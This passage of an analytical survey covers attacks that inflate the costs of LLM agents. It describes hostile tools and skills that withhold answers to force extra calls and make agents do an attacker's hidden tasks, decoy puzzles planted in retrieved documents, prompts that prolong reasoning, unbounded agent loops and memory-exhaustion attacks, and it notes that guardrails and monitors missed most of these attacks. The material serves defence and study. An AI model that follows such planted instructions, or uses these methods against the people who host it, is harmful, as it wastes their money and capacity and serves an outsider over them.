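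Compression appeared clearly best in a test that was easy for it. The researchers designed both the tasks and the procedure that extracted the facts, whereas a real host would have to pick out the useful parts of results from tools it had never seen. The sessions were also tiny. The typical saving was about a hundredth of a cent per task, which buys fewer than a thousand fresh input tokens at those models' prices. The percentages therefore don't show the cost of keeping history during a long attack, which, judging by the formula, would be much higher.

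Deletion does better in some other studies. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that hiding older tool results halved the cost. The agents solved about as many problems as they did when a model summarized the history instead.

*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of shortening history over nearly 35,000 runs with three open-weight models. One of them, a Qwen model, solved 53.7% of its SWE-bench problems when the host cleared old tool results and 53.0% when the host kept everything. Clearing the results also cut the estimated input cost by 29%. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 methods tested with the same model lowered its success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points.

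The difference probably depends on whether the agent can get the information back. A coding agent that has lost the contents of a file can open the file again, and Satish and colleagues suspect that this is why their agents coped better on SWE-bench. In the Zhang experiment, a deleted fact could not be recovered.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. If the missing text came from a hostile tool, the agent would have to call that tool again, which would give the attacker another chance to respond.

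Deleting old text also interferes with caching because it changes the middle of the history. Suppose a hostile result of 10,000 tokens has 30,000 tokens of newer text after it, and a cached read costs a tenth of the normal price. Keeping the result costs the equivalent of 1,000 full-price tokens per call. Deleting it means storing the 30,000 newer tokens in the cache again, which costs 34,500 full-price tokens more than reading them from the cache would have. The deletion therefore saves money only after about 35 more calls, or about 147 with the cheapest cached reads.

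Deleting old tool results frequently therefore saves little money. In tests by Satish and colleagues, clearing them after every step reduced the cost of running Qwen to 95% of the cost of keeping everything. Clearing them only once the history passed a set length reduced it to 71%, with a similar success rate.

Clearing old tool results too late also costs money. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears them automatically. By default, it waits until the input passes 100,000 tokens, then keeps only the three most recent results. In the example with a 2,000-token prompt and 1,000-token results, the agent would make 99 calls and use about 5 million input tokens before the feature cleared anything. Developers can lower the threshold and require each clearing to remove enough text to justify losing the cache.

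A host avoids most of this trade-off by shortening a long result before the model first reads it. The provider then stores only the short version, so there is nothing to delete later. But the host has to choose what to cut before any of the model's output can show which parts the task requires.

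## Tools and skills that stretch a task into many calls

Shortening long tool results does little against a tool that returns short results but keeps prompting the agent to do more work. Because billing repeats with each call, an attacker can raise the bill by prolonging a task, but has to keep the agent from giving up. If a tool never provides the answer, the agent tries something else or reports a failure, and the user learns that the tool is faulty. A more careful attacker withholds the answer for a while and then supplies it.

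### How a tool withholds its answer

Suppose the agent, while helping the developer find a broken library, calls a tool that looks up which library versions work together. A normal tool would return the versions at once, but a malicious one responds that the lookup is in progress and that the agent must first complete another step, such as sending back a long text in a fixed format. If the agent shortens the text, the tool returns an error and requests it again. After several rounds, the tool returns the correct versions and the agent passes them on. The developer has waited longer than usual but sees nothing wrong with the answer.

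The text the agent wrote along the way was useless, but the agent had little reason to suspect this, because genuine services often deliver results page by page or require several verification steps before releasing data. An attacker can also put the instructions for the useless steps in a skill.

Earlier attacks on language models mostly tried to make a single answer as long as possible. Hosts and providers cap the output of each model call, so a single answer can't exceed the cap of M tokens. A tool that keeps the agent going for n calls raises the maximum to nM, because the cap applies to each call separately. With a cap of 16,384 tokens and six calls, the maximum is 98,304 output tokens, or about $1.47 at the $15 per million assumed earlier.

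### Output, energy and other users

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested this attack in January 2026 with the same cap and number of tool calls. They took tools from the ToolBench and BFCL benchmarks and turned each into an MCP server. They then changed only the text the agent sees, such as progress and error messages. An automated search tried small edits to this text and kept the ones that made agents write more while still finishing the task.

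The researchers tried the attack on six models, with 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL. They used a simulated agent whose tools returned fixed placeholder data, and each request needed only one tool. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, with output cost calculated at $15 per million tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Honest output tokens | Output tokens under attack | Factor | Cost of output under attack |
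|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | $0.86 |
| Llama 3.3, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | $1.23 |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | $1.35 |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | $1.28 |

The factor of 658 is the highest in the study, but it comes from the attack that produced the least output. Mistral Large normally answered these requests in 87 tokens, which cost about a tenth of a cent, so almost any extra work would have produced a large factor. Seed-32B produced the most output under attack but had one of the lowest factors.

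These costs exclude input tokens, which Zhou and colleagues treated as secondary. If the 57,255 tokens were spread evenly over six tool calls and the host kept them all in context, the input to later calls would include about 200,000 tokens of useless text in total. Without caching, that would add 60 cents to the 86 cents.

Agents usually still gave the right answer. With honest tools, they answered correctly on 84 to 100% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Under attack, they both went through the long process and answered correctly on 76 to 96%. The typical drop was about 7 percentage points, though one model lost 19. The true drop may be smaller, because the attack figures leave out correct answers from agents that skipped the useless work.

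An operator who runs models on its own hardware doesn't pay by the token, but the attack still uses up energy and capacity. Zhou and colleagues measured energy use at 100 to 560 times the normal level. For Llama 3.3 on ToolBench, the total rose from 5.6 watt-hours to about 3,160. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs less than 50 cents, so the lost capacity probably matters more.

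While a model works on a request, its graphics processors (GPUs) hold intermediate values for the text in memory. The attack raised peak use of this memory from typically under 1% to between 35 and 74%. An ordinary workload on the same hardware slowed by about half on average, and by 35 to 66% depending on the model and benchmark. The server was handling 25 requests at a time, so the slowdown probably reflects many attacked sessions at once, and a single attacked user would slow the others much less.

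### Defences that look for harmful text

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether existing defences would catch the attack, including a perplexity filter, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and can catch attacks that read like gibberish. They set the filter's threshold at the highest score among the benign tools' descriptions, which was between 39 and 94 depending on the scoring model. The malicious text scored 11 to 15, so the filter let it through.

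They also asked the agent's model to watch its own behaviour for anything suspicious, and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, judge the complete record of each session. Each of these monitors flagged less than 3% of the attacks. The monitors often flagged a different attack, which plants an unrelated puzzle to make the model reason longer. The useless work in a tool-calling attack looks like part of the user's task, so it stands out less.

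This result is weak evidence about monitors built to catch waste, because safety models look for harmful content and these sessions contained none. Ordinary requests produced at most 1,298 output tokens on average, so a monitor that compared output with the amount each tool normally requires would probably have flagged 57,000. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents with their normal behaviour, but did not test this. An attacker who knew about such a monitor could also request less output to try to avoid detection.

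Caps on tokens and tool calls per session limited the damage. The attack used as much of the allowance as it could, and most models still completed the useless work within it. At the assumed price, a cap of 10,000 output tokens would limit output costs to 15 cents per request, but the owner still wouldn't know which tool was responsible.

### Agents that write scripts

Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, put a similar process into a skill and installed it in OpenClaw. The current version, revised in November 2026, replaces the earlier factor of six to seven with measurements on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents used real model services and had the tools of a normal installation, including a command line and a Python interpreter.

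The skill came in three strengths, which demanded more rounds and more text each time. The table compares the strongest with an ordinary request.

| Model | Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary | 13,337 | 267 | $0.019 | Yes |
| | Attacked | 218,697 | 1,273 | $0.286 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Ordinary | 54,011 | 719 | $0.008 | Yes |
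| | Attacked | 154,844 | 3,667 | $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary | 60,593 | 343 | $0.187 | Yes |
| | Attacked | 310,394 | 5,333 | $1.011 | No |

Across all three strengths, input grew by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. The costs are upper limits, because Dong and Lu priced all input at full list price even though most of it came from the cache. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, the attacked Gemini request would cost about 6 cents and the ordinary one about 0.6 cents, so the attack would multiply the cost by 11 instead of 15.

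The agents used scripts to generate nearly all of the text that the skill demanded. DeepSeek wrote its script early, while Gemini first wrote some of the text itself. DeepSeek's input stayed between 148,000 and 155,000 tokens at all three attack strengths. The researchers also tried changing the required text in every round to keep the agent from reusing its earlier work, but DeepSeek updated its script to match. In one successful run, it needed only two more tool calls than for an ordinary request, so it presumably completed several rounds with one script.

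The attack still added cost when the agent used a script, because the agent had to read the skill's instructions, write the script and check the results. Most of the extra cost came from input tokens, because each extra model call included the conversation so far.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more effort on trial and error. At the highest strength, its history outgrew the context limit, so the host compressed the history and the agent continued, but the agent never returned the expected answer. The attempt cost about $1.01, compared with 19 cents for an ordinary request. An attacker who only wants to waste money would prefer this run to the successful ones, though it would be a failure for one who wants to stay hidden. The token count for this run is less exact than the others because Dong and Lu combined figures from before and after the compression.

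Even when the answer is correct, the user may notice the attack. One attacked Gemini run took 56 seconds longer and made six more tool calls than the matching ordinary run. A user could see the extra calls in a chat window that displays every call, but might miss them in a terminal that displays only short progress messages. If the agent runs on a schedule with nobody watching, the only signs may be in the logs and the bill.

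That Gemini run used 8.9 times as many tokens as its matching ordinary run, although the main results give a factor of 16.4 for the same attack. Dong and Lu don't say how many runs their medians are based on, so the exact factors deserve little weight. The range is more informative, and it is far below 658.

### Why the amplification figures differ

The highest factor in *Beyond Max Tokens* is 40 times the highest one in *Clawdrain*, although the attacks work in much the same way. Much of the gap comes from the baseline. Zhou and colleagues counted only output tokens, and their simulated agent wrote very few for a simple request. Dong and Lu's main factor counts input tokens. An ordinary request in OpenClaw already used 13,000 to 61,000 of these, because OpenClaw sends long instructions and descriptions of skills and tools with every model call.

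Using a different baseline can remove most of the difference. If the attack on Mistral Large had added its 86 cents of output to an ordinary 19-cent Claude request in OpenClaw, the total would have been 5.6 times the ordinary cost. That is close to the factor of 5.4 that Dong and Lu measured for Claude.

The real agents also did much less of the useless work. None wrote more than 5,333 output tokens, while the simulated ones averaged at least 57,255. The simulated agents had only the hostile tool and couldn't run a script. Zhou and colleagues also refined the attack for each tool and model, whereas Dong and Lu used the same skill for all three models. *Clawdrain* is therefore the better guide to a coding agent or personal assistant with command-line access. *Beyond Max Tokens* may be the better guide to a customer service assistant that can look up orders but can't run code.

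Attacks that depend on this kind of tuning may not work well on other models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, optimized hostile tools against GLM-4.6 and raised its token cost to 32.4 times the normal level, counting each output token as five input tokens. When they used the tools on four other models without retuning the tools, the average was 2.7 times. Agents running the other models called the hostile tools less often, but the difference was far too small to explain a twelvefold drop. An attacker who doesn't know which model will call the tool should therefore expect much less than the highest published factor.

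In other experiments, the amplification factor mainly reflects the host's limits. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied business software whose customers can add their own tools and pay a flat subscription, so the software company pays for any waste. The hostile customer adds a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that it has before stopping. If new activity keeps the job from finishing, the agent keeps checking. In a task that normally took five tool calls, an agent running a Qwen model made 40 calls when the limit was 40 turns and 200 when the limit was 200. The amplification factor was therefore 8 or 40, depending on the turn limit the researchers chose.

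*OverServe* also shows that recent models are still vulnerable. On tasks from five business benchmarks, the attack multiplied calls by an average of 10.3 across four models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest increase, a factor of 4.1, but on another benchmark, AppWorld, it made about 2,720 API requests (calls from one program to a function of another) instead of 29. That 94-fold increase was the highest in the study. The agent could take only 60 steps, so it must have averaged at least about 45 requests per step, presumably because it wrote code that checked over and over. Scripts saved tokens in *Clawdrain*, but here they probably multiplied the load on other services.

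In a separate set of runs, Yu and colleagues found that total token use rose 8.7-fold, but only 1.6-fold by an estimate that counted repeated input once.

The attack in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) would probably produce the largest bills, although the agents often failed. The study took Qwen-Code, a coding agent with 44 ordinary tools, and added 14 simple ones that send it round in circles. On seven programming problems, average token use rose from 45,900 to 6.5 million with the model MiniMax-M2, a factor of 142, and from 334,300 to 33.8 million with GLM-4.6, a factor of 101. If all of GLM-4.6's tokens were fresh input at $3 per million, the average problem would cost about $101.

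A few runaway sessions account for much of that. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens. Some sessions used up their entire budget without answering. In a separate test of programming tasks, three models' accuracy fell below 10%. Users would notice failures like these, so the attack loses the main advantage of a tool that eventually answers, which is that it is hard to notice.

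The table compares the highest factors. The costs for Zhou and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use the assumed prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, while the other two use list prices.

| Study | Highest factor | What it compares | Cost under attack | Normal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | Input of a whole session with input of its first model call | $3.40 (most expensive session) | $0.025 (most expensive honest session) |
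| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output tokens with and without the attack | $0.86 (output only) | $0.0013 |
| Lee and colleagues | 142 | All tokens with and without the attack | $19.50 (if all were input) | $0.14 |
| Yu and colleagues | 94 | API requests with and without the attack | Not measured | Not measured |
| Dong and Lu | 16 | Input tokens with and without the attack | $0.29 | $0.02 |

The attack with a factor of 142 produces a bill nearly six times as large as the one with a factor of 14,293. To compare these attacks, an operator needs the cost per task and the number of tasks that could involve the hostile tool. At 10,000 tasks a day, the Gemini result from *Clawdrain* would add about $2,700 to the daily bill, or about $570 if cached input cost a tenth of the normal price.

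### Work done for the attacker

A hostile tool can also make the agent do work that the attacker wants done, whereas the extra computation in all of the attacks above is useless to everyone. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that normally works as advertised but occasionally adds an unrelated task to its result. It collects the agent's answer on the next call, then returns what the user had asked for. They tested it on models from four families, using exam questions as the extra tasks.

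The agents completed the attacker's task in 77% of attempts. An extra task used about 19% as many tokens as a normal request and added about 3% to the waiting time. These increases are well within ordinary variation, so monitoring for high bills would be unlikely to detect the attack. On one benchmark, the Qwen agent used fewer tokens on average with the attack (45,335) than without it (50,280), because it happened to take shorter routes through the users' tasks.

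It is an inefficient way to steal computation, though. An extra task typically used more than 6,000 tokens, mostly because the agent reread its context while answering. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost the victim about 2 cents, while the attacker could probably have gotten the answer to one exam question by paying for a few hundred tokens. The scheme would only be worthwhile if the attacker had many victims and spent almost nothing on each.

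An attacker who can send messages to an agent may not need a hostile tool. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Access*, wrote 900 requests asking agents to use their owners' resources for someone else, for instance by training an outsider's model on a project's GPU. In simulated environments, 84% succeeded in OpenClaw and 72% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Requests that targeted a quota, a budget or running time succeeded 94% of the time in OpenClaw. Agents were much more likely to use a resource for an outsider than to hand it over.

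Zeng and colleagues reduced the attack success rate in OpenClaw from 84% to 24% with a check that runs before the agent starts. A small model identifies which resources the request would use, and ordinary code compares the requester's verified identity with a list of permissions. Success on permitted tasks fell only from 90% to 89%. But the check examines only the initial request, so it would miss LeechHijack, in which an authorized user asks for something permitted and the attacker's task arrives later in a tool result.

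## Inputs that make the model reason longer

An attacker can also raise the bill by making the model reason longer before it answers, without adding any tool calls. A reasoning model works through a problem in text, trying, checking and revising steps, before it writes its answer, and providers bill this text as output. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) note in *OverThink* that OpenAI and Anthropic hide the reasoning from users, so two identical answers can have very different prices and users can't see why.

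The length of a model's reasoning depends on the input. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models wrote an average of 1,222 reasoning tokens for simple factual questions and 12,338 for problems from a mathematics contest. At the $15 per million output tokens assumed earlier, that is about 2 cents per factual question and 19 cents per contest problem. An attacker tries to make a simple question cost as much as a contest problem.

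### From sponge examples to endless answers

This kind of attack predates reasoning models. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues published a study of sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. They work because two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples raised energy use and delay roughly 30-fold in language models whose internals the attacker could see. One input also increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

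Later attacks targeted the special end token that a language model produces to stop writing. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) describes a search for prompts that make this token unlikely, so that the model continues until it reaches its length limit. On 13 models, the prompts multiplied the cost of a query by about 2 to 13. However, the search needs access to the model's internals, and the method works poorly on newer models. When Liu and colleagues tried it on ten of them, the answers averaged at most 731 tokens, and input filters flagged every prompt.

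### Decoy problems in retrieved documents

In the OverThink attack, the attacker plants a decoy problem in a web page or document that the agent will retrieve, along with a reason for the model to solve it and leave it out of the answer. The model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user's question. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals or to the user's request.

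Easier problems can make better decoys than harder ones. Three models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longer when they can check each small step.

A general-purpose decoy was tested on nine models. The table shows the results for seven of them on FreshQA, a set of factual questions that the models answered using Wikipedia pages.

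| Model | Honest reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens under attack | Factor | Accuracy, honest and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91%, 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13 | 76%, 72% |
| Grok | 960 | 10,590 | 11 | 73%, 70% |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6 | 84%, 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 6 | 89%, 87% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5 | 78%, 83% |
| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 3 | 60%, 60% |

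With 100 questions per model, accuracy changes of this size could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell more in some other tests, from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 on a set of murder mysteries and from 100% to 90% for Grok on SQuAD, another set of factual questions.

The largest relative increase in reasoning tokens in the study, a factor of 46, came from o1 on SQuAD. The model used only 160 reasoning tokens per question without the attack and 7,440 with it, almost the same as under attack on FreshQA. SQuAD passages are also short, whereas the FreshQA pages added about 7,000 input tokens that the owner pays for with or without the attack. At the assumed prices, the attack raises the cost of the whole call from 0.3 to 11 cents on SQuAD, a factor of 34, and from 3 to 13 cents on FreshQA, a factor of 4.

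An attacker who tailors the decoy to one document can do more damage. The strongest tailored version made GPT-5 write 15,500 reasoning tokens. Accuracy did not fall, but traces of the decoy appeared in some answers.

Three guardrail products, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, flagged none of the attacks, presumably because a puzzle contains nothing harmful. Kumar and colleagues also had a second model filter the retrieved text for relevance. This removed the extra reasoning caused by tailored decoys, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30 or 40% (the paper gives both figures). With the general-purpose decoy, reasoning stayed at six times the normal level and accuracy fell to zero, apparently because the filter kept the puzzle and discarded the useful text.

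Rewording the retrieved text worked better. For the general-purpose decoy, it cut reasoning to half the level without an attack, with 50% accuracy. For the tailored decoy, it cut reasoning to 1.5 times that level, with 40% accuracy. These accuracies deserve little weight because they are all multiples of ten, which suggests a very small sample, and because the undefended attack supposedly raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. A filter that looks for stray puzzles might also miss *CODE* (2026), an attack that plants contradictions in the retrieved documents instead.

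### Newer models and coding agents

Newer models are not clearly more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, those 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents. Kumar and colleagues' results are mixed. GPT-5 wrote 66% more than the older o3-mini on attacked FreshQA questions but 40% less on attacked SQuAD questions. They nevertheless conclude that models are becoming more vulnerable.

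They also put decoys in the files that coding agents read. Decoys in skill files had the largest effect, shown here for Codex running GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and the open-source OpenCode running Kimi K2.6.

| Agent | Reasoning tokens, honest and attacked | Factor | Output tokens, honest and attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 186, 795 | 4.3 | 2,657, 9,929 | 3.7 |
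| Claude Code | 225, 622 | 2.8 | 2,495, 10,545 | 4.2 |
| OpenCode | 722, 9,175 | 12.7 | 182, 389 | 2.1 |

All three agents still produced programs that passed every test. The paper rates Claude Code the most robust because its reasoning grew least, but its output grew the most. The agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the decoy, so an owner who monitored only the hidden reasoning would miss most of the cost in Codex and Claude Code.

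### Attacks through the user's own request

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who is a customer of the model service and sends prompts directly, unlike in OverThink, where the attacker controls a document and someone else pays. The attack treats the model as a black box. An automated search sends 20-token prompts, measures the length of each answer, and keeps adjusting the prompts to make the answers longer.

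On four of the eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the search needed only about 10,000 tokens to find a prompt that produced a 4,096-token answer, the test's limit. The other four took up to 100,000 tokens. The examples with reported prices cost between 2 and 44 cents. Prompts found for one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, so an attacker has to repeat the search for each target. Li and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and these prompts contain no legitimate question that the model could get wrong.

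When the attacker pays for the tokens, the harm is to the shared server. Li and colleagues ran a small model on four older gaming graphics cards and sent it ten prompts a minute. Each prompt took the server about four minutes, so around 40 were soon running at once. After about 80 prompts, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed. Commercial providers have far more capacity, so the result mainly applies to organizations that host their own models.

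On a larger server, a fairer queue kept the service running. The server generated up to 1,024 tokens for each request before moving it to the back of the queue. This slowed legitimate requests for long answers, and several attackers at once could still clog the queue.

ReasoningBomb is also delivered in the user's request, but its prompts read like ordinary puzzles. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write them and tested them on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The reasoning models generated 19,263 reasoning tokens on average, about 1.6 times as many as for the contest problems. Filters on the input and the start of the output flagged 1.6% of the attacks and 1.1% of the harmless contest problems, so they barely distinguished the two.

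The Sponge Tool Attack makes an easy request seem to need careful work, so the agent makes extra tool calls. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) had a language model reword users' requests while keeping their meaning. They tested six models on 1,775 examples from 13 datasets, with a limit of 15 tool calls. The average increase in tool calls ranged from 1.0 for GPT-4.1-nano to 3.3 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Some runs had much larger increases, including one in which a multiple-choice question went from one call to all 15.

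The change in accuracy ranged from −2.6 to +0.9 percentage points across four agent frameworks. Li and Wang counted calls rather than tokens or money, so the increase in cost is unknown. The models they tested were also small or old.

### Output caps and reasoning budgets

Reasoning counts toward the output cap, so the cap limits how much a single model call can cost. At $15 per million tokens, the output costs at most 6 cents with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 49 cents with a cap of 32,768. ReasoningBomb made one model's answers average 32,530 tokens, close to the larger cap. But a decoy that stays in the context could trigger the same reasoning again on the next call.

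Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which one request in ten was an attack.

| Output cap | Share of computing time used by attacks | Fall in honest requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8K tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16K tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32K tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

The server handled one request at a time, and the honest requests were short factual questions. Both choices favour the attacker, but a lower cap clearly helps.

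The drawback is that a low cap also cuts off honest reasoning. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates the questions that a model finishes within the cap from those it doesn't. If F is the share it finishes, then

accuracy = F · (accuracy when finished) + (1 − F) · (accuracy when cut off)

Suppose a model finishes 90% of its tasks. It gets 80% of those right and 10% of the unfinished ones right, so its accuracy is 73%. If a tighter cap on reasoning lets it finish only 60%, its accuracy falls to 52%, and the tasks it no longer finishes are the ones that require the most reasoning.

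A low token cap can also turn an attack that raises the owner's bill into an outage. In the OverThink test, o1 wrote an average of 7,150 reasoning tokens per attacked FreshQA question. With a cap of 4,096, a typical run would stop before the answer. The owner would pay 6 cents and get no answer, whereas without the cap they would pay 11 cents and usually get a correct one.

Lower effort settings are meant to shorten the model's reasoning without cutting it off. On o1, the OverThink attack produced 10,180 reasoning tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort, so the low setting roughly halved the cost. The amplification factor was slightly higher at low effort, 14 against 13, because the model also reasoned less when it wasn't under attack. Some systems choose the effort level automatically, so a hostile document might raise it. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the choice on the user's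 question alone, but did not test this.

Developers can also train a model to stay within a token budget. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured how penalizing reasoning beyond 2,048 tokens during training affected accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on problems that had previously taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken 2,048 or more. A 512-token budget would stop more waste, but it reduced accuracy on the study's main test to 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a length penalty.

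Better handling of unfinished reasoning recovers some of the lost accuracy. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) stopped models after 1,500 tokens. Accuracy was 71.7% when the same model had to answer immediately, and 75.8% when a separate decision model read the unfinished reasoning and chose the answer. The second method cost about a third as much as uncapped reasoning.

Training that targets only redundant text may shorten reasoning with little loss of accuracy. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, reduced a small Qwen model's average output on maths problems from 6,132 to 2,026 tokens, while its accuracy went from 62.4% to 62.3%. Another model lost 3.5 points of accuracy. The problems were not adversarial, and a model trained this way may still reason at length about a decoy.

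*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software meant to separate useful reasoning from waste while the model is still writing. It tracks which earlier parts of the text the model draws on and intervenes when the pattern resembles a loop. It reduced the share of runs that got stuck in loops by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, and largely preserved performance on legitimate tasks. But it has to read and change the model's internal values, so an agent's owner who rents the model from a provider can't install it.

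## Loops that nothing stops

Some agents can keep running without a malicious tool because their own code contains a loop with no reliable way out. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an infinite agentic loop, a cycle in which the agent keeps calling models or tools, or adding to its stored text, with no effective limit on the cycle. The loop may nearly always end by itself on ordinary tasks, but an attacker only has to find one input that keeps it running.

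### A loop that the model controls

The simplest version looks like this:

```
repeat:
    send the history to the model
    if the answer contains no tool call: stop
    run the tool
    add the answer and the tool result to the history
```

In the search for the broken library, the loop stops if the search results answer the question and the model writes its answer without a tool call. If the results point to another page, the model will probably fetch that page too. The loop has no other way to stop, so whether it ends depends on what the model writes, which depends partly on text written by strangers.

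Hou and colleagues found a loop of this kind in Bisheng, an open-source agent platform. The loop is in the code that connects the platform to one model provider, where a developer checking the agent's main loop might not look. A "break" command in the code ends only an inner step. If the model calls any tool other than web search, the program appears to send it the same input again.

A loop that adds to its history eventually ends, because the history outgrows the longest input the model accepts. With the 2,000-token starting prompt and 1,000-token results used earlier, and a price of $3 per million input tokens, a model that accepts 200,000 tokens would reach that limit after 199 calls and about $60. A model that accepts a million tokens would reach it after 999 calls and about $1,500, or about $154 if cached input cost a tenth of the normal price. If the host compresses the history whenever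 it gets long, this limit no longer ends the loop.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a safer loop. The loop allows 50 steps by default and finishes when a fixed test confirms that the agent has reached the goal. It hands the task to a person if the last three steps made no progress or the budget has run out, but the budget check does nothing unless the developer sets a budget.

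### Why a limit can miss the cycle

Loops often start with a tool error. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent set-ups in which the host passes the error to the model, which decides whether to try again. All three have a limit of 25 or 40 rounds. Without such a limit, a model that keeps retrying after a permanent error could run indefinitely.

Repair steps can also form a loop. Many programs check the format of the model's output and call the model again if it is wrong. Hou and colleagues describe a planner in a project called LiteRAG that discards the error and requests a new plan until one passes, with no cap on attempts. When the model returns an empty answer, an NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant adds a message requesting a real one and calls the model again, so its history grows with each failed repair.

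Several agents can get into a loop even when each has a working limit. Suppose a writing agent may take 40 turns per run, and a reviewing agent sends the work back whenever it finds a fault. Each rejection starts a new run with another 40 turns. After 25 full runs, the writer has taken 1,000 turns without exceeding its limit, and only a limit on the whole exchange would stop the loop.

A shared budget can fail when agents spend from it at the same time. If several agents check the balance before any of them records a purchase, they can all spend the same money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this fault, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. When the program made the agents access the balance one at a time, none of the 30 runs overspent.

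### How many projects have such loops

To find these loops, Hou and colleagues wrote software that traces cycles among an agent's model calls, tools and hand-offs, then checks whether a limit covers each one. They ran it on 6,549 Python projects on GitHub that use any of eight agent frameworks. It found 340 possible loops, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

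| How the cycle forms | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after a failure | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Restarted runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

That is about one project in 140. The true share is probably higher, because the software covers only those eight frameworks and missed seven other loops that the researchers found. But a project needed only one GitHub star to be included, so some of the 47 may have hardly any users.

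The researchers confirmed the loops without running the agents, so they showed that the code permits endless repetition but not that any particular input causes it. In 26 of the loops, stopping depends on the model's output, and in 28, a tool's behaviour can trigger another retry. Only 19 loops add to their history as they run. The other 49 would cost less per turn but probably wouldn't reach the model's input limit, so they could run for longer.

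### Filling memory and disk space

An agent can also exhaust the resources of the machine it runs on. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., USENIX Security 2026) describes AgentDoS, a program that sends requests to an agent and refines them until the agent's server stops responding. AgentDoS found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. In one case, an attacker could ask the agent to load the same large file a thousand times in a single conversation, and the agent would keep every copy in memory until the memory ran out.

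Another agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which Luo and colleagues estimate at roughly 300 megabytes, and capped the number of messages per session. But it never deleted the files, and neither limit restricted their total size across sessions. An attacker could open new sessions and download a file in each, and 34 downloads of that size would fill a 10-gigabyte disk.

Most of the agents tested were probably more vulnerable than they would be on a large company's servers, because the researchers gave each one only the minimum memory and disk space it required. The attacker must also be able to send the agent requests, and the attack causes an outage rather than a large model bill. AgentDoS found nothing in Bisheng, the platform whose unbounded loop Hou and colleagues describe, so a developer who tests for one of these failures can easily miss the other.

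### Instructions to repeat

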